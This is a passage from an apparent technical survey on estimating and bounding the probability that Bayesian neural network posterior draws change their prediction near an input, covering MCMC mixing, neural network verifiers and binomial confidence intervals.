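Here λ measures how strongly the chain's next state depends on its current one. If a function of the weights has an average of zero under the chain's long-run distribution, replacing it with its expected value one step later, given the current weights, shrinks its typical size, and λ is the largest fraction of that size that can remain. Independent draws have λ = 0, and a chain that hardly moves has λ close to 1. The difference 1 − λ is the spectral gap.

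With λ = 9/11, the factor in the exponent is 1/10, so the formula matches the heuristic exactly. The 292 draws count as 29, and restoring the error bound of 0.075 takes about 2,920 draws. The result is now a theorem, but it holds only under two conditions.

The user must know λ or an upper bound on it. Gyori and Paulin (2014), in *Hypothesis testing for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, note that the gap is often unknown and propose estimating it from the chain's output. This makes the bound heuristic again, because a chain stuck in one region can move quickly within it, so the estimated gap can be large even when the true gap is tiny.

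The chain must also start in its long-run distribution. Kachaiev gives a correction for other starts. If the starting density is nowhere more than M times the long-run density, the failure probability grows by a factor of at most M. A chain that starts at one fixed set of trained weights has no finite M. The usual remedy is burn-in, which means discarding the early draws. *Hoeffding's lemma for Markov Chains and its applications to statistical learning* (2018) proves an error bound for averages taken after burn-in, but the starting distribution must still have a suitable density. Gyori and Paulin discard at least 30/(1 − λ) draws, or 165 when λ is 9/11.

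### Separate chains, thinning and diagnostics

Running n separate chains from independent random starts and keeping only the last draw of each makes the draws exactly independent. The ordinary bound then holds for the distribution q of a chain's last draw, and it doesn't require knowing λ. All remaining error comes from the difference between q and the posterior.

Running many chains is feasible for small networks, since Kobialka and colleagues ran up to 10,000 on networks with four hidden layers of 16 units. *Analyzing MCMC Output* (2019) warns that many short runs can keep a large bias, and recommends running each chain for as long as one would run a single chain, even when larger networks make shorter chains tempting.

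With only a few chains, one can treat the proportion of ones in each chain as a single independent observation between 0 and 1. Ten chains then give a valid error bound of about 0.41 at the same failure probability, however strongly the draws within each chain are correlated. That bound is too wide for most purposes, but comparing the chains can still reveal sampling problems. Suppose four chains of 73 draws contain 2, 3, 2 and 30 changing networks. The pooled estimate of p is 37/292, or 0.13, and a formula for independent draws would give an error bound of 0.075, but the fourth chain alone gives an estimate of 0.41.

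The R-hat diagnostic measures such disagreement. It is the square root of the ratio between the variance estimated from all chains together and the average variance within a chain. It should be close to 1, but in this example it is about 1.19. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019) recommends using draws only if R-hat is below 1.01 and the effective sample size exceeds 400. The second threshold is meant to keep the variance and correlation estimates stable, and even 292 independent draws would fail it.

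The choice of quantity used to compute R-hat matters as much as the threshold. Izmailov and colleagues found R-hat below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but very large values for some individual weights. Poor mixing of the weights can be harmless if the chains sit in equivalent copies of the same region. Good mixing of the predictions at the test images is not sufficient either, because p depends on the worst input in T. Sommer and Rügamer consider both weight-based and prediction-based diagnostics problematic for Bayesian networks. The most direct diagnostic for p is to compute R-hat and the autocorrelation time from the yes-or-no outcomes of checking each sampled network on T. If p is near 0 or 1, there will be too few outcomes of one kind, and a continuous quantity from the same check is more informative, such as the smallest lead of the predicted class over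 the runner-up within T.

Thinning means using only every k-th draw. For a given run it throws information away and increases the variance, but it pays when processing a draw is expensive, as verification is. *Statistically efficient thinning of a Markov chain sampler* (2015) counts k units of computation to advance the chain k draws, plus the cost of evaluating the draw that is kept. Suppose that verifying one network costs as much as generating 100 draws, and that the correlation again falls by a factor of 9/11 per draw:

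- Checking every draw costs 101 units each time, and ten checks are worth one independent draw, which makes 1,010 units per effective draw.
- Checking every 20th draw costs 120 units, and the correlation between checked networks is only 0.018, so an effective draw costs about 124 units.

Thinning also works with the rigorous bound, because if the original chain has a given λ, the chain made of every twentieth draw has a value of at most λ²⁰. If λ is 9/11, checking about 303 networks instead of 2,920 is enough for the error bound of 0.075. Sommer and Rügamer object to discarding draws by default, since disk space is cheap and the draws may be useful later. Storing every draw but verifying only every twentieth is consistent with their advice.

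### A stored set or fresh draws

The way a system uses its networks determines whether the distance from the posterior matters. Many systems save a fixed set of draws and use the same ones for every input. If the claim concerns a network picked at random from that set, p is the share of networks in the set that change their prediction in T. If 90 of 720 stored networks change their prediction, p is exactly 0.125. No confidence bound is needed, provided every check gives a definite and correct answer.

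If verifying all 720 networks would take too long, one can verify a random sample drawn from the set with replacement. These draws are independent and come from exactly the right distribution, so both assumptions hold. This is true even though the stored networks came from a strongly correlated chain, because the chain only determined which networks are in the set.

Other systems draw new weights while running, for example by leaving dropout switched on. The networks they use are drawn from q, so the right quantity is p_q rather than p_post, even if q approximates the posterior badly.

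The exact posterior matters when the claim is about Bayesian inference, for example that it makes networks harder to fool. Izmailov and colleagues advise caution in judging true Bayesian neural networks by the behaviour of variational inference or stochastic-gradient samplers. A count of networks drawn from q can support such a claim only with separate evidence that q and the posterior give nearly the same probability of a changed prediction.

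### Errors in the model

Even unlimited independent draws from the exact posterior would describe only the model the user specified. The prior is part of that model, and more data do not necessarily remove its influence. Fisher and Marzouk found that, in some constructed examples, predictions became no more certain when the network and the training set grew in proportion. Kobialka and colleagues show that in networks with many redundant units, the posterior spread of individual weights approaches their prior spread. A different prior could therefore give a different p for the same data.

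The likelihood can also be wrong. Image classifiers often train on randomly altered copies of each picture, and Izmailov and colleagues point out that the resulting objective has no clean interpretation as a likelihood. Some users sharpen the posterior by raising it to a power above 1, which changes the distribution p refers to. If the model is too restrictive to contain the truth, the posterior can become what Fisher and Marzouk call "confidently wrong" and concentrate on false predictions as data accumulate.

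More accurate sampling of the posterior can make a system perform worse outside its training conditions. HMC was more accurate than variational inference on normal images, but on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images its accuracy was 70.9%, compared with 75.4% for variational inference. Errors in the training set also carry over to the posterior. If most 50 km/h signs in the training set are labelled as 80 km/h, the posterior favours networks that repeat the mistake, and p can be close to 0 for a sign that nearly all of them misread.

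## Checking each drawn network for an input that changes its prediction

The counting method assumes that every check is correct, but checking even one fixed network correctly is hard. Some available tools miss inputs that change the prediction, while others sometimes cannot prove that no such input exists when there is none.

Let c be the class that the drawn network predicts at x*. At any input x, its lead over another class j is f_c(x) − f_j(x). The prediction is constant if the lead over every other class stays above 0 throughout T, so the check is to find the smallest lead in T. A single input with a negative lead shows that the prediction changes, but proving that it is constant requires a lower bound above 0 on the lead over every other class that holds for all inputs in T. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property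 it proves is true, and complete if it proves every true property.

Two tiny networks can illustrate the methods. Each takes a single number x, with x* = 0 and T the interval from −1 to 1. Each has the same two hidden neurons, with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with 0:

h₁ = max(0, 2x + 1)  and  h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1)

Class A leads class B by h₁ − h₂ + 0.5 in the first network and by h₁ − 4h₂ + 0.5 in the second. Both leads are 1.5 at x*. In the first network, the lead never falls below 0.5, so the prediction is constant. In the second, the lead falls to −0.5 at x = 1, so the prediction changes.

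### Gradient attacks

An attack uses the gradient of the network's output to search for an input that changes the prediction. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient at x* and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that lowers the predicted class's score. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues used, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step takes the input outside T, PGD moves it to the nearest point in T. Users often repeat the search from random starting points.

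Both attacks fail on the second network when they start from x*. The lead increases with x there, so they move left and end at x = −1, where the lead is 0.5. The inputs that change the prediction lie between 0.92 and 1. PGD finds them only if it starts above 0.5, and a random start in T has a 25% chance of being there. Ten random starts all miss with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the network on the input it found. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) point out in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* that a failed attack does not prove that no input changes the prediction. How often attacks fail depends heavily on the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic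 tool that uses PGD to look for inputs that change the prediction. On 200 problems with CIFAR-100 image classifiers, SuperSimple found such inputs for 33, as many as the winning verifier. On 60 problems from a benchmark that includes inputs designed to be hard for PGD to find, SuperSimple found none and the winner found 45.

The attack also has to target each drawn network separately, as Cardelli and colleagues did, because the input that changes the prediction can differ between networks.

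### Interval and linear bounds

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the network with a range. For a weighted sum, the lower limit uses the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. On the first network, the calculation is:

1. Since x lies between −1 and 1, 2x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, and 2x − 1 between −3 and 1.
2. After the ReLU, h₁ lies between 0 and 3, and h₂ between 0 and 1.
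3. The lead h₁ − h₂ + 0.5 therefore lies between 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and 3 − 0 + 0.5 = 3.5.

The lower limit is negative, so the method cannot prove that the prediction is constant, even though the prediction is constant. The limit is too low because the calculation combined h₁ = 0, which requires x to be at most −0.5, with h₂ = 1, which requires x = 1, and no input meets both conditions. In deeper networks, these overestimates of the output range accumulate from layer to layer.

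Linear bound propagation keeps track of the shared dependence on x by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. The input of h₂ runs from −3 to 1, and the line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph over that range gives h₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2. For h₁, any line α(2x + 1) with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower limit. Together they give

lead ≥ α(2x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 = (2α − 0.5)x + α

With α = 1, the lower limit falls to −0.5 at x = −1, which is no better than the interval result. With α = 1/4, the term in x vanishes and the lead is at least 0.25 everywhere, which proves the prediction is constant. Modern verifiers search for good values of α by gradient ascent.

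Both methods are sound but incomplete, so a negative lower limit does not settle whether the network's prediction changes. The shape of T can also prevent a proof. Wicker and colleagues assume that T is a box and suggest enclosing any other shape in one. A proof for the box covers the original set, but a failed proof may be due to a corner of the box that lies outside the original set. The same bounds can also cover a range of weights, which gives a way to bound the safety probability without sampling error.

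### Branch and bound, and integer programming

Branch and bound makes these methods complete by splitting any problem they leave undecided. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the verifier picks a ReLU and treats positive and negative inputs to it as separate cases. The ReLU is exactly linear in each case, which usually makes the bounds tighter. The verifier splits again wherever the bounds are still inconclusive.

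In the first network, a single split on the sign of 2x − 1 is enough to prove that the prediction doesn't change, even with plain intervals. If x is below 0.5, then h₂ = 0 and the lead is at least 0.5. If x is 0.5 or more, h₁ is at least 2 and h₂ is at most 1, so the lead is at least 1.5. In the second network, both neurons are linear when x ≥ 0.5, and the lead is 5.5 − 6x. This reaches −0.5 at x = 1, so the verifier has found an input that changes the prediction.

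| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest lead found by an attack from x* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lower limit from intervals | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Lower limit from lines with the best α | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Exact minimum, from branch and bound | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A network with N ReLUs has at most 2 to the power of N combinations of signs, and it is linear once all the signs are fixed, so the search must eventually end. Searching every combination would take too long for large N, but good bounds usually settle most branches before all the signs are fixed. Ren and colleagues report trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems for five networks that classify digits or small photographs. They also found that the bounds nearly always improve along a branch, so a verifier can split several ReLUs at once and skip subproblems that it would probably fail to prove. This cut the average time by 17% to 30% on 500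 problems.

Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice of signs as equations for a general-purpose solver. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output h satisfies

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

where a is either 0 or 1. With a = 0 the constraints force h = 0, and with a = 1 they force h = z. The solver then minimises the lead over all inputs in T and all values of a. If a may also take values between 0 and 1, the problem becomes much easier and the upper limit on h is the same straight line as in linear bound propagation. Szász and colleagues warn that such solvers may use shortcuts that break soundness.

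### The reachability method of 2018

For small image regions, Cardelli and colleagues used the method of Ruan and colleagues, which needs to know only a Lipschitz constant K for the network, a number such that the output changes by at most K times the distance between two inputs. The method therefore works with any type of layer that has such a constant, including the sigmoid and softmax layers that many verifiers of the time could not handle.

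The lead in the first network has K = 2. It is 0.5 at x = −1 and 2.5 at x = 1. Between two evaluated points, the lead is at least the average of the two values minus K times half the distance, which here is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The lead could be that low only at x = −0.5, so the method evaluates the network there and gets 0.5. Each of the two resulting pieces has a lower limit of 0, and one more evaluation in each raises the overall limit to 0.25. Because this limit is above 0, the five evaluations prove that the prediction is constant. In general, the method keeps evaluating the point where the lower limit is lowest, and stops when the gap between that limit and the lowest value found is within a chosen tolerance.

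With several inputs, the searches are nested, so each evaluation in the search over the first input requires a complete search over the remaining ones. If every search took ten evaluations, eight pixels would need 100 million. An adaptive version reduces this number by choosing which searches to continue. Ruan and colleagues tested eight-pixel regions of 14 by 14 images, on networks with up to 19 layers. In one example, the probability of the digit 0 was 99.95%, and no change to the eight pixels could lower it below 74.36%. Cardelli and colleagues also restricted T to a small region of each digit to keep the computation manageable. Enlarging T can increase p but cannot decrease it, so their estimates are not upper bounds for changes to the whole image.

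The proof is valid only if K is large enough. To speed up the search, Ruan and colleagues estimate K from the steepest slope seen so far, multiplied by a factor above 1. They argue that this doesn't affect convergence in the limit, but a real search stops after finitely many evaluations. In the example, the first two evaluations show a slope of only 1, half the true maximum. If K is underestimated, the method can stop before finding a narrow dip.

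### What current verifiers can decide

The annual verification competition gives every tool the same problems and time limits. Eleven teams entered in 2026, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

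These are some of the results of α,β-CROWN on image classifiers:

| Networks | Weights | Time limit | Proven constant | Change found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, residual | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
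| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of weights is a poor predictor of how hard a problem is. In some of the VGG-16 problems, only one pixel may change, so T is tiny. The transformers are a thousand times smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

The share of undecided problems could be lower among draws from a posterior than in the table, because the organisers of the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks had removed the problems that a basic verifier could solve. It could also be higher, because many of the benchmark networks were specially trained to be robust or easy to verify. Networks drawn from an ordinary posterior have had no such training and may well be harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues also report an unfiltered test on six networks trained for verifiability, with 10,000 images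 each and a limit of 1,000 seconds. The undecided share was 4.99% overall and ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% between networks.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer in the main track that the organisers scored as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers, and α,β-CROWN gave one. False proofs are hard to detect. The tool ACT declared all 200 transformer problems proven, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's designers had already removed the problems for which PGD found an input that changes the prediction, so a program that always answered "proven" could have received the same score. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, one can run a second verifier on the networks declared proven and treat a network as undecided if the two verifiers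 disagree.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers prove a statement about exact real numbers, but the network in use computes with floating-point numbers of limited precision. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The order of additions also affects the result, and parallel hardware can change that order between runs. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the ideal network and still be wrong about the program that runs. They built networks that behave normally in theory but misclassify under a particular precision or order of operations. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already shown how to construct adversarial images that exploit floating-point error.

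Posterior draws aren't designed to exploit a verifier's rounding errors, so these errors probably matter only for networks whose smallest lead is close to 0. A cautious rule is to count a network as proven constant only if the lower bound on its lead exceeds a small margin, and otherwise as undecided. The margin is a heuristic unless the rounding error has a proven bound.

An input that appears to change the prediction also needs to be checked. The competition confirms a counterexample only if the input lies exactly within T and a fixed reference program reproduces the violation. If the output misses the requirement by at most 0.0001, the tool gets its points but cannot refute another tool's proof. To estimate p, one should run the candidate input through the same program that the system uses. If the claim concerns stored images, one must first round the colour values to whole levels, since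 rounding can undo the change in prediction. A proof over the continuous box already covers every stored image in it.

### Recording three outcomes

A practical procedure starts with the cheapest check:

1. Draw a network and record its class at x*.
2. Attack it with PGD from several starting points. If a confirmed input in T has a different class, record "changed".
3. Otherwise, compute linear bounds. If the lead over every other class stays above 0, record "proven constant".
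4. Otherwise, run branch and bound up to a time limit. Record "changed" or "proven constant" if it reaches an answer, and "undecided" if it does not.

SuperSimple uses only the attack and the linear bounds. In the main track, it found 1,007 changing inputs, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but completed only 544 proofs, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982. Most of the heavy computation is therefore in proving that networks are constant. Suppose 300 draws give 30 changed networks, 240 proven constant and 30 undecided. If the attack finds all 30 changes, the other 270 networks go to the verifier. With a limit of 1,000 seconds each, they could take up to 75 hours on one machine for a single test point.

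The true number of changing networks among the 300 is unknown, but it lies between 30 and 60. The estimate of p is therefore somewhere between 0.10 and 0.20. To allow for sampling error, one applies an exact binomial bound at each end, using the Clopper–Pearson method:

- The one-sided 97.5% lower bound for 30 changes in 300 draws is 0.068.
- The one-sided 97.5% upper bound for 60 changes in 300 draws is 0.250.

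Each bound fails with probability at most 2.5%, so the range from 0.068 to 0.250 contains p with probability at least 95%. Both bounds increase with the count, so using 30 in place of a larger true count can only reduce the lower bound, and using 60 in place of a smaller one can only raise the upper bound. Besides the usual conditions on the draws, the guarantee requires correct verdicts only for the networks recorded as changed or proven constant.

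The networks don't all need the same time limit. One may rerun the undecided networks for longer or with another verifier after seeing the results, because this affects only how much is known about the draws. If all 30 undecided networks turned out to be constant, the range would narrow to 0.068 to 0.140. The remaining width would be sampling error, which only more draws can reduce.

Dropping the undecided networks would estimate the probability of a change only among networks that the tools can decide. That probability equals p only if undecided networks change their predictions equally often, which there is little reason to expect because the hardest networks to decide tend to be those whose smallest lead is close to 0. The estimate would be 30/270, or 0.11, with a 95% interval that ends at 0.155. If all 30 undecided networks change, the proportion in the full sample is 0.20, well above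 that interval. If none do, 0.11 is slightly too high. Drawing replacements until 300 networks are decided has the same bias.

If attacks are the only check, every network that survives is undecided. The count then estimates the attack's success rate, which is at most p. An error bound of 0.075 means that the estimate is probably within 0.075 of that success rate, but p could be anywhere up to 1. The lower bound is still valid for p, so 30 successful attacks in 300 draws show, with 97.5% confidence, that p is at least 0.068. Cardelli and colleagues used attacks in this way for their larger networks, and describe the aim as measuring vulnerability to known attacks. If an incomplete verifier is the only check, counting every network without a proof as changed gives a valid upper bound on p, but no lower bound above 0.

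## Setting the number of networks in advance

Every draw has to go through the verifier, so the number of draws largely determines the cost of an estimate. Fixing that number beforehand requires a precise target. Let p̂ be the proportion of drawn networks that change their prediction. The usual target is

P(|p̂ − p| > θ) ≤ γ

where θ is the error bound and γ the failure probability. Cardelli and colleagues set both to 0.075 in all their experiments, so in a long series of repeated experiments at most 7.5% may give an estimate more than 0.075 away from p. They call γ the "confidence", while Budde and colleagues use the same letter for 1 − γ, which can confuse anyone comparing the two papers.

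### The Okamoto bound

A short argument gives a number of draws that works for every p. Let Z be 1 if a check finds a change and 0 otherwise.

1. For any s > 0, the average of exp(s(Z − p)) is at most exp(s²/8), whatever p is.
2. For n independent outcomes these averages multiply, so the average of exp(sn(p̂ − p)) is at most exp(ns²/8).
3. By Markov's inequality, p̂ exceeds p by θ or more with probability at most exp(ns²/8 − snθ).
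4. This is smallest at s = 4θ, where it equals exp(−2nθ²).

The same steps cover errors in the other direction, which doubles the total:

P(|p̂ − p| > θ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nθ²)

Masashi Okamoto proved this for yes-or-no outcomes in 1959. Many papers call it the Hoeffding bound, after a later extension to other bounded quantities, or the Chernoff bound, after the technique. Setting the right-hand side equal to γ and solving for n gives

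n = ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

For θ = γ = 0.075, the numerator is 3.283 and the denominator 0.01125, so n is 291.9 and 292 draws are enough. Increasing precision requires far more additional draws than increasing confidence. Halving θ to 0.0375 raises the number to 1,168, while dividing γ by ten raises it only to 497.

Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, used the same formula for Bayesian networks that steer a simulated car. One event whose probability they estimate is that a drawn network's steering angle for the current camera image is close to the angle the system has chosen. They note that other schemes may need fewer draws, but that knowing the number beforehand makes it trivial to run the draws in parallel. Verification can also be run this way, with 292 machines checking 292 networks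 at once.

The bound is conservative because it has to hold for every p. At p = 0.5, the hardest case, the estimate from 292 draws is off by more than 0.075 in about 1.2% of experiments, well below the permitted 7.5%. At p = 0.1, this happens in fewer than one in 10,000.

### The Clopper–Pearson interval

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the number of changes, which is known for each p because the outcomes are yes or no. After k changes in n draws, the upper limit is the p at which k or fewer changes would have probability γ/2, and the lower limit is the p at which k or more would. In the earlier example of 3 changes in 20 draws, the upper limit was 0.38 because only 2.5% of experiments would give three or fewer changes if p were 0.38.

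The formula is

lower = B(γ/2; k, n − k + 1)  and  upper = B(1 − γ/2; k + 1, n − k)

where B(u; a, b) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability u. Statistical software provides this function. If k = 0 the lower limit is 0, and if k = n the upper limit is 1.

The upper limit falls below the true p only when the probability of a count that low or lower is under γ/2. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit for high counts, so the interval misses p with probability at most γ. Because the count is a whole number, the coverage jumps up and down as p varies, and *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) notes that it is above the stated level for almost all values of p.

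To fix n in advance, one needs to know how wide the interval can become. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) proved in *What Are the Odds?* that it is widest when exactly half of the draws are ones. One can therefore set k = n/2 and try values of n until the width is at most 2θ. For θ = γ = 0.075, this gives 152 draws instead of 292. The guarantee applies to the midpoint of the interval, so the midpoint is the number to report, rather than the raw proportion, which is lower when there are few changes.

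Budde and colleagues made the same comparison for an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence. The Okamoto bound requires 18,445 draws, and Clopper–Pearson at most 9,701. They recommend Clopper–Pearson and advise against using the Okamoto bound to estimate probabilities. Of the eight existing model-checking tools in their survey that accept a fixed number of runs, five use a method with guaranteed coverage, and three of those five use the Okamoto bound.

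Clopper–Pearson is also the better choice for reporting the result once the draws are done, because its width depends on how many networks change. If 15 of 292 networks change, the estimate is 0.051. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is then 0.029 to 0.083, whereas the Okamoto bound at the same confidence gives 0 to 0.131. Computing the interval after every draw and stopping once it is narrow enough voids the guarantee unless the procedure corrects for the repeated checks.

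### Why the textbook interval fails near 0 and 1

Introductory statistics courses teach a simpler interval, often named after Abraham Wald:

p̂ ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n )

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It treats p̂ as normally distributed and substitutes p̂ for p in the formula for the spread. Both steps fail when changes are rare. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) points out that after a count of 0 the interval is [0, 0], as if p were known to be exactly 0.

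For 292 draws and p = 0.005, a count of 0 occurs in 23% of experiments. The interval then misses p every time, so its coverage is about 77% instead of 95%. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, computed the coverage for 600 draws, the number that the Wald formula prescribes for an error of 0.04 if p is assumed to be 0.5:

| True p | Coverage of the "95%" Wald interval |
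|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.5% |
| 0.01 | 93.1% |
| 0.001 | 45.2% |
| 0.0001 | 5.8% |

The failure is dangerous here because it makes networks look safer than they are. The intervals that miss p mostly come from experiments in which no network changed its prediction, and for those experiments the formula implies perfect robustness.

Statisticians often recommend the Wilson or Agresti–Coull interval instead, since both behave much better near 0 and 1 and are shorter than Clopper–Pearson. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) rejects the Wald interval for general use and reports good coverage and length for Wilson's. But these intervals reach their stated coverage only on average over p and fall short for some values, so Budde and colleagues classify them as unsound. Average coverage gives little assurance for a safety claim about one test point, where p has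 a single fixed value. Meggendorfer and colleagues had accepted a corrected version of Wilson's interval, but Budde and colleagues classify that version as unsound too, because its coverage drops below the stated level at high confidence when p is close to 0 or 1.

### Showing that p is below a limit

Often nobody needs the value of p, only assurance that it is below some limit η. The robustness definition of Cardelli and colleagues sets such a limit. The cheapest evidence is a run of draws without a single change. If p were η or more, n independent draws would all be constant with probability at most (1 − η)ⁿ. Requiring this to be at most γ gives

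n ≥ ln(γ) / ln(1 − η)

At 95% confidence, a limit of 0.01 requires 299 draws and a limit of 0.0001 requires 29,956. For a small limit η, the number is close to 3/η. The formula is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit for a count of 0, so it is just as rigorous.

The two methods can therefore give very different upper bounds on p from the same data. If none of 292 networks changes its prediction, the Okamoto bound with γ = 0.075 shows only that p is at most 0.075, while the zero-change rule with the same γ shows that p is below 0.009.

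The rule has two practical weaknesses. First, the verifier must prove that every network is constant, because an undecided network counts as a change. With 29,956 networks, a verifier that fails on one in a thousand leaves about 30 undecided. Second, even at ten seconds per network, the checks would take about three and a half days on one machine.

An acceptable posterior can also fail. If p is 0.001, a tenth of the limit of 0.01, 26% of experiments with 299 draws still contain at least one change. Allowing for one change raises the number of draws needed to support the same claim from 299 to 473, and a posterior with p = 0.001 then passes 92% of the time instead of 74%. The allowance must be chosen before sampling starts. Someone who plans 299 draws, sees one change and then extends the run to 473 has had two chances to pass, which raises the failure probability above 5%.

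### The sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test also answers a question about a limit, and it fixes the decision rule in advance instead of the number of draws. The user replaces the limit with two values, p₀ below it and p₁ above it. The range between them is the indifference region, in which either answer is acceptable. After each draw the test updates a ratio L, which says how much more probable the outcomes so far would be under p₁ than under p₀:

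- L starts at 1.
- A changed network multiplies L by p₁/p₀.
- A constant network multiplies L by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀).
- If L reaches 1/γ, the test stops and decides that p is above the limit.
- If L falls to γ, the test stops and decides that p is below it.

With these thresholds, each kind of wrong decision has probability at most γ when p is outside the indifference region. Wald's own thresholds are slightly less strict, so the error rates satisfy this bound only approximately.

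With a limit of 0.1, an indifference region from 0.05 to 0.15 and γ = 0.05, the test stops once L rises to 20 or falls to 1/20. A network that changes its prediction triples L, and a constant network multiplies it by 0.895. The test therefore answers "above" if the first three networks all change their predictions, and "below" if the first 27 are all constant. Each change adds about ten to the number of constant networks needed for "below". The test takes about 31 draws on average if p is 0.01, and about 55 if p is 0.05. It takes longest when p is inside the indifference region, where the answer matters least.

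The test's thresholds already account for repeated checks, so checking repeatedly does no harm. Budde and colleagues consider the test sound as long as the indifference region is understood as its margin of error. In the example, therefore, if p were 0.15 or more, the test would return "below" at most 5% of the time, but a "below" result does not show that p is under 0.1. Narrowing the region makes the claim more precise but the test longer. The test gives no estimate of p, so it suits a pass-or-fail requirement better than a comparison between posteriors.

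### Absolute and relative error

An absolute error of 0.075 is reasonable when p is near 0.5, but it makes the estimate nearly uninformative when p is near 0.01. An estimate of 0.01 is then compatible with any p from 0 to 0.085, so the share of drawn networks that change their prediction could be anything from none to about one in twelve. McGrath and Burke therefore recommend setting the margin of error in proportion to p, and consider 10% to 50% of p a sensible range.

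The cost of this choice grows as p shrinks. These are their figures for the number of draws at which a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval has a margin of 40% of p:

| p | Margin | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 3,300 |
| 0.001 | 0.0004 | 34,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000004 | 34 million |

The relative precision depends mainly on the number of changes observed, and each change takes 1/p draws on average. *Sequential schemes for frequentist estimation of properties in statistical model checking* (Jegourel, Sun and Dong, 2017) describes a method by Osamu Watanabe that keeps drawing until the number of changes exceeds a preset total, so it never stops if p is 0. For a relative error of 10% at 99% confidence, the total is about 1,750. In the paper's simulations, the method took an average of 17,479 draws for p = 0.1, 175,092 for p = 0.01 and 1.75 million for p = 0.001.

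No number of draws fixed in advance can guarantee a given relative error for every p, because p may be so small that the draws contain no change. The user has to guess p roughly, perhaps from a small pilot run, or choose a value of p below which precision no longer matters. Using the Okamoto bound with an absolute error small enough for a rare event takes even more draws. One system that Jegourel and colleagues tested fails with a probability of about 0.0005, and the bound would require 184 million runs for an absolute error of 0.0001 at 95% confidence.

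### Making rare changes less rare

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution g, under which changes are more common, and corrects for this by weighting. With weight vectors w₁ to w_n drawn from g, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ Z_i q(w_i)/g(w_i)

where Z_i is 1 if the network with weights w_i changes its prediction. A network that g produces ten times as often as q counts for a tenth.

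The method requires the ratio q/g for each changed network. This ratio is easy to compute when q is a Gaussian from variational inference or the Laplace approximation. The density of the exact posterior is known only up to the factor P(D), so P(D) must also be estimated. *Multiscale Structural Reliability Analysis in high dimensions with Tensor Trains* (2026) does this for engineering structures by writing the failure probability under a posterior as a ratio and estimating the numerator and denominator separately. The resulting estimate has a small bias.

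Finding a good g is the harder requirement. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that in fairly general settings the number of draws must be about e raised to a KL divergence. Here the divergence is KL(q′ ‖ g), where q′ is q restricted to the networks that change their prediction. If g = q, the divergence is ln(1/p), which gives about 1/p draws, as in plain counting.

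A well-chosen g can greatly reduce this number. Suppose q is Gaussian and a network changes its prediction whenever one particular combination of its weights is more than 3.09 standard deviations above its mean, so p = 0.001. Moving the mean of g to that threshold makes half of the draws change, and e to the power of the divergence falls from 1,000 to about 3.6. An untargeted g increases it. If g raises the standard deviation of each of 4.3 million weights by 1%, the divergence is in the hundreds, and no feasible number of draws would suffice. Choosing g well is difficult because nobody knows in advance which combinations of weights make a network change its prediction somewhere in T.

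A bad choice of g may also go unnoticed. Beh, Flayac and colleagues note in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) that the estimate is 0 whenever no draw from g produces the rare event. If a changed prediction has probability 0.001 under g, this happens in 37% of experiments with 1,000 draws. The usual error bounds, Okamoto and Clopper–Pearson, don't apply because they require outcomes of 0 or 1, while the weighted outcomes can be arbitrarily large.

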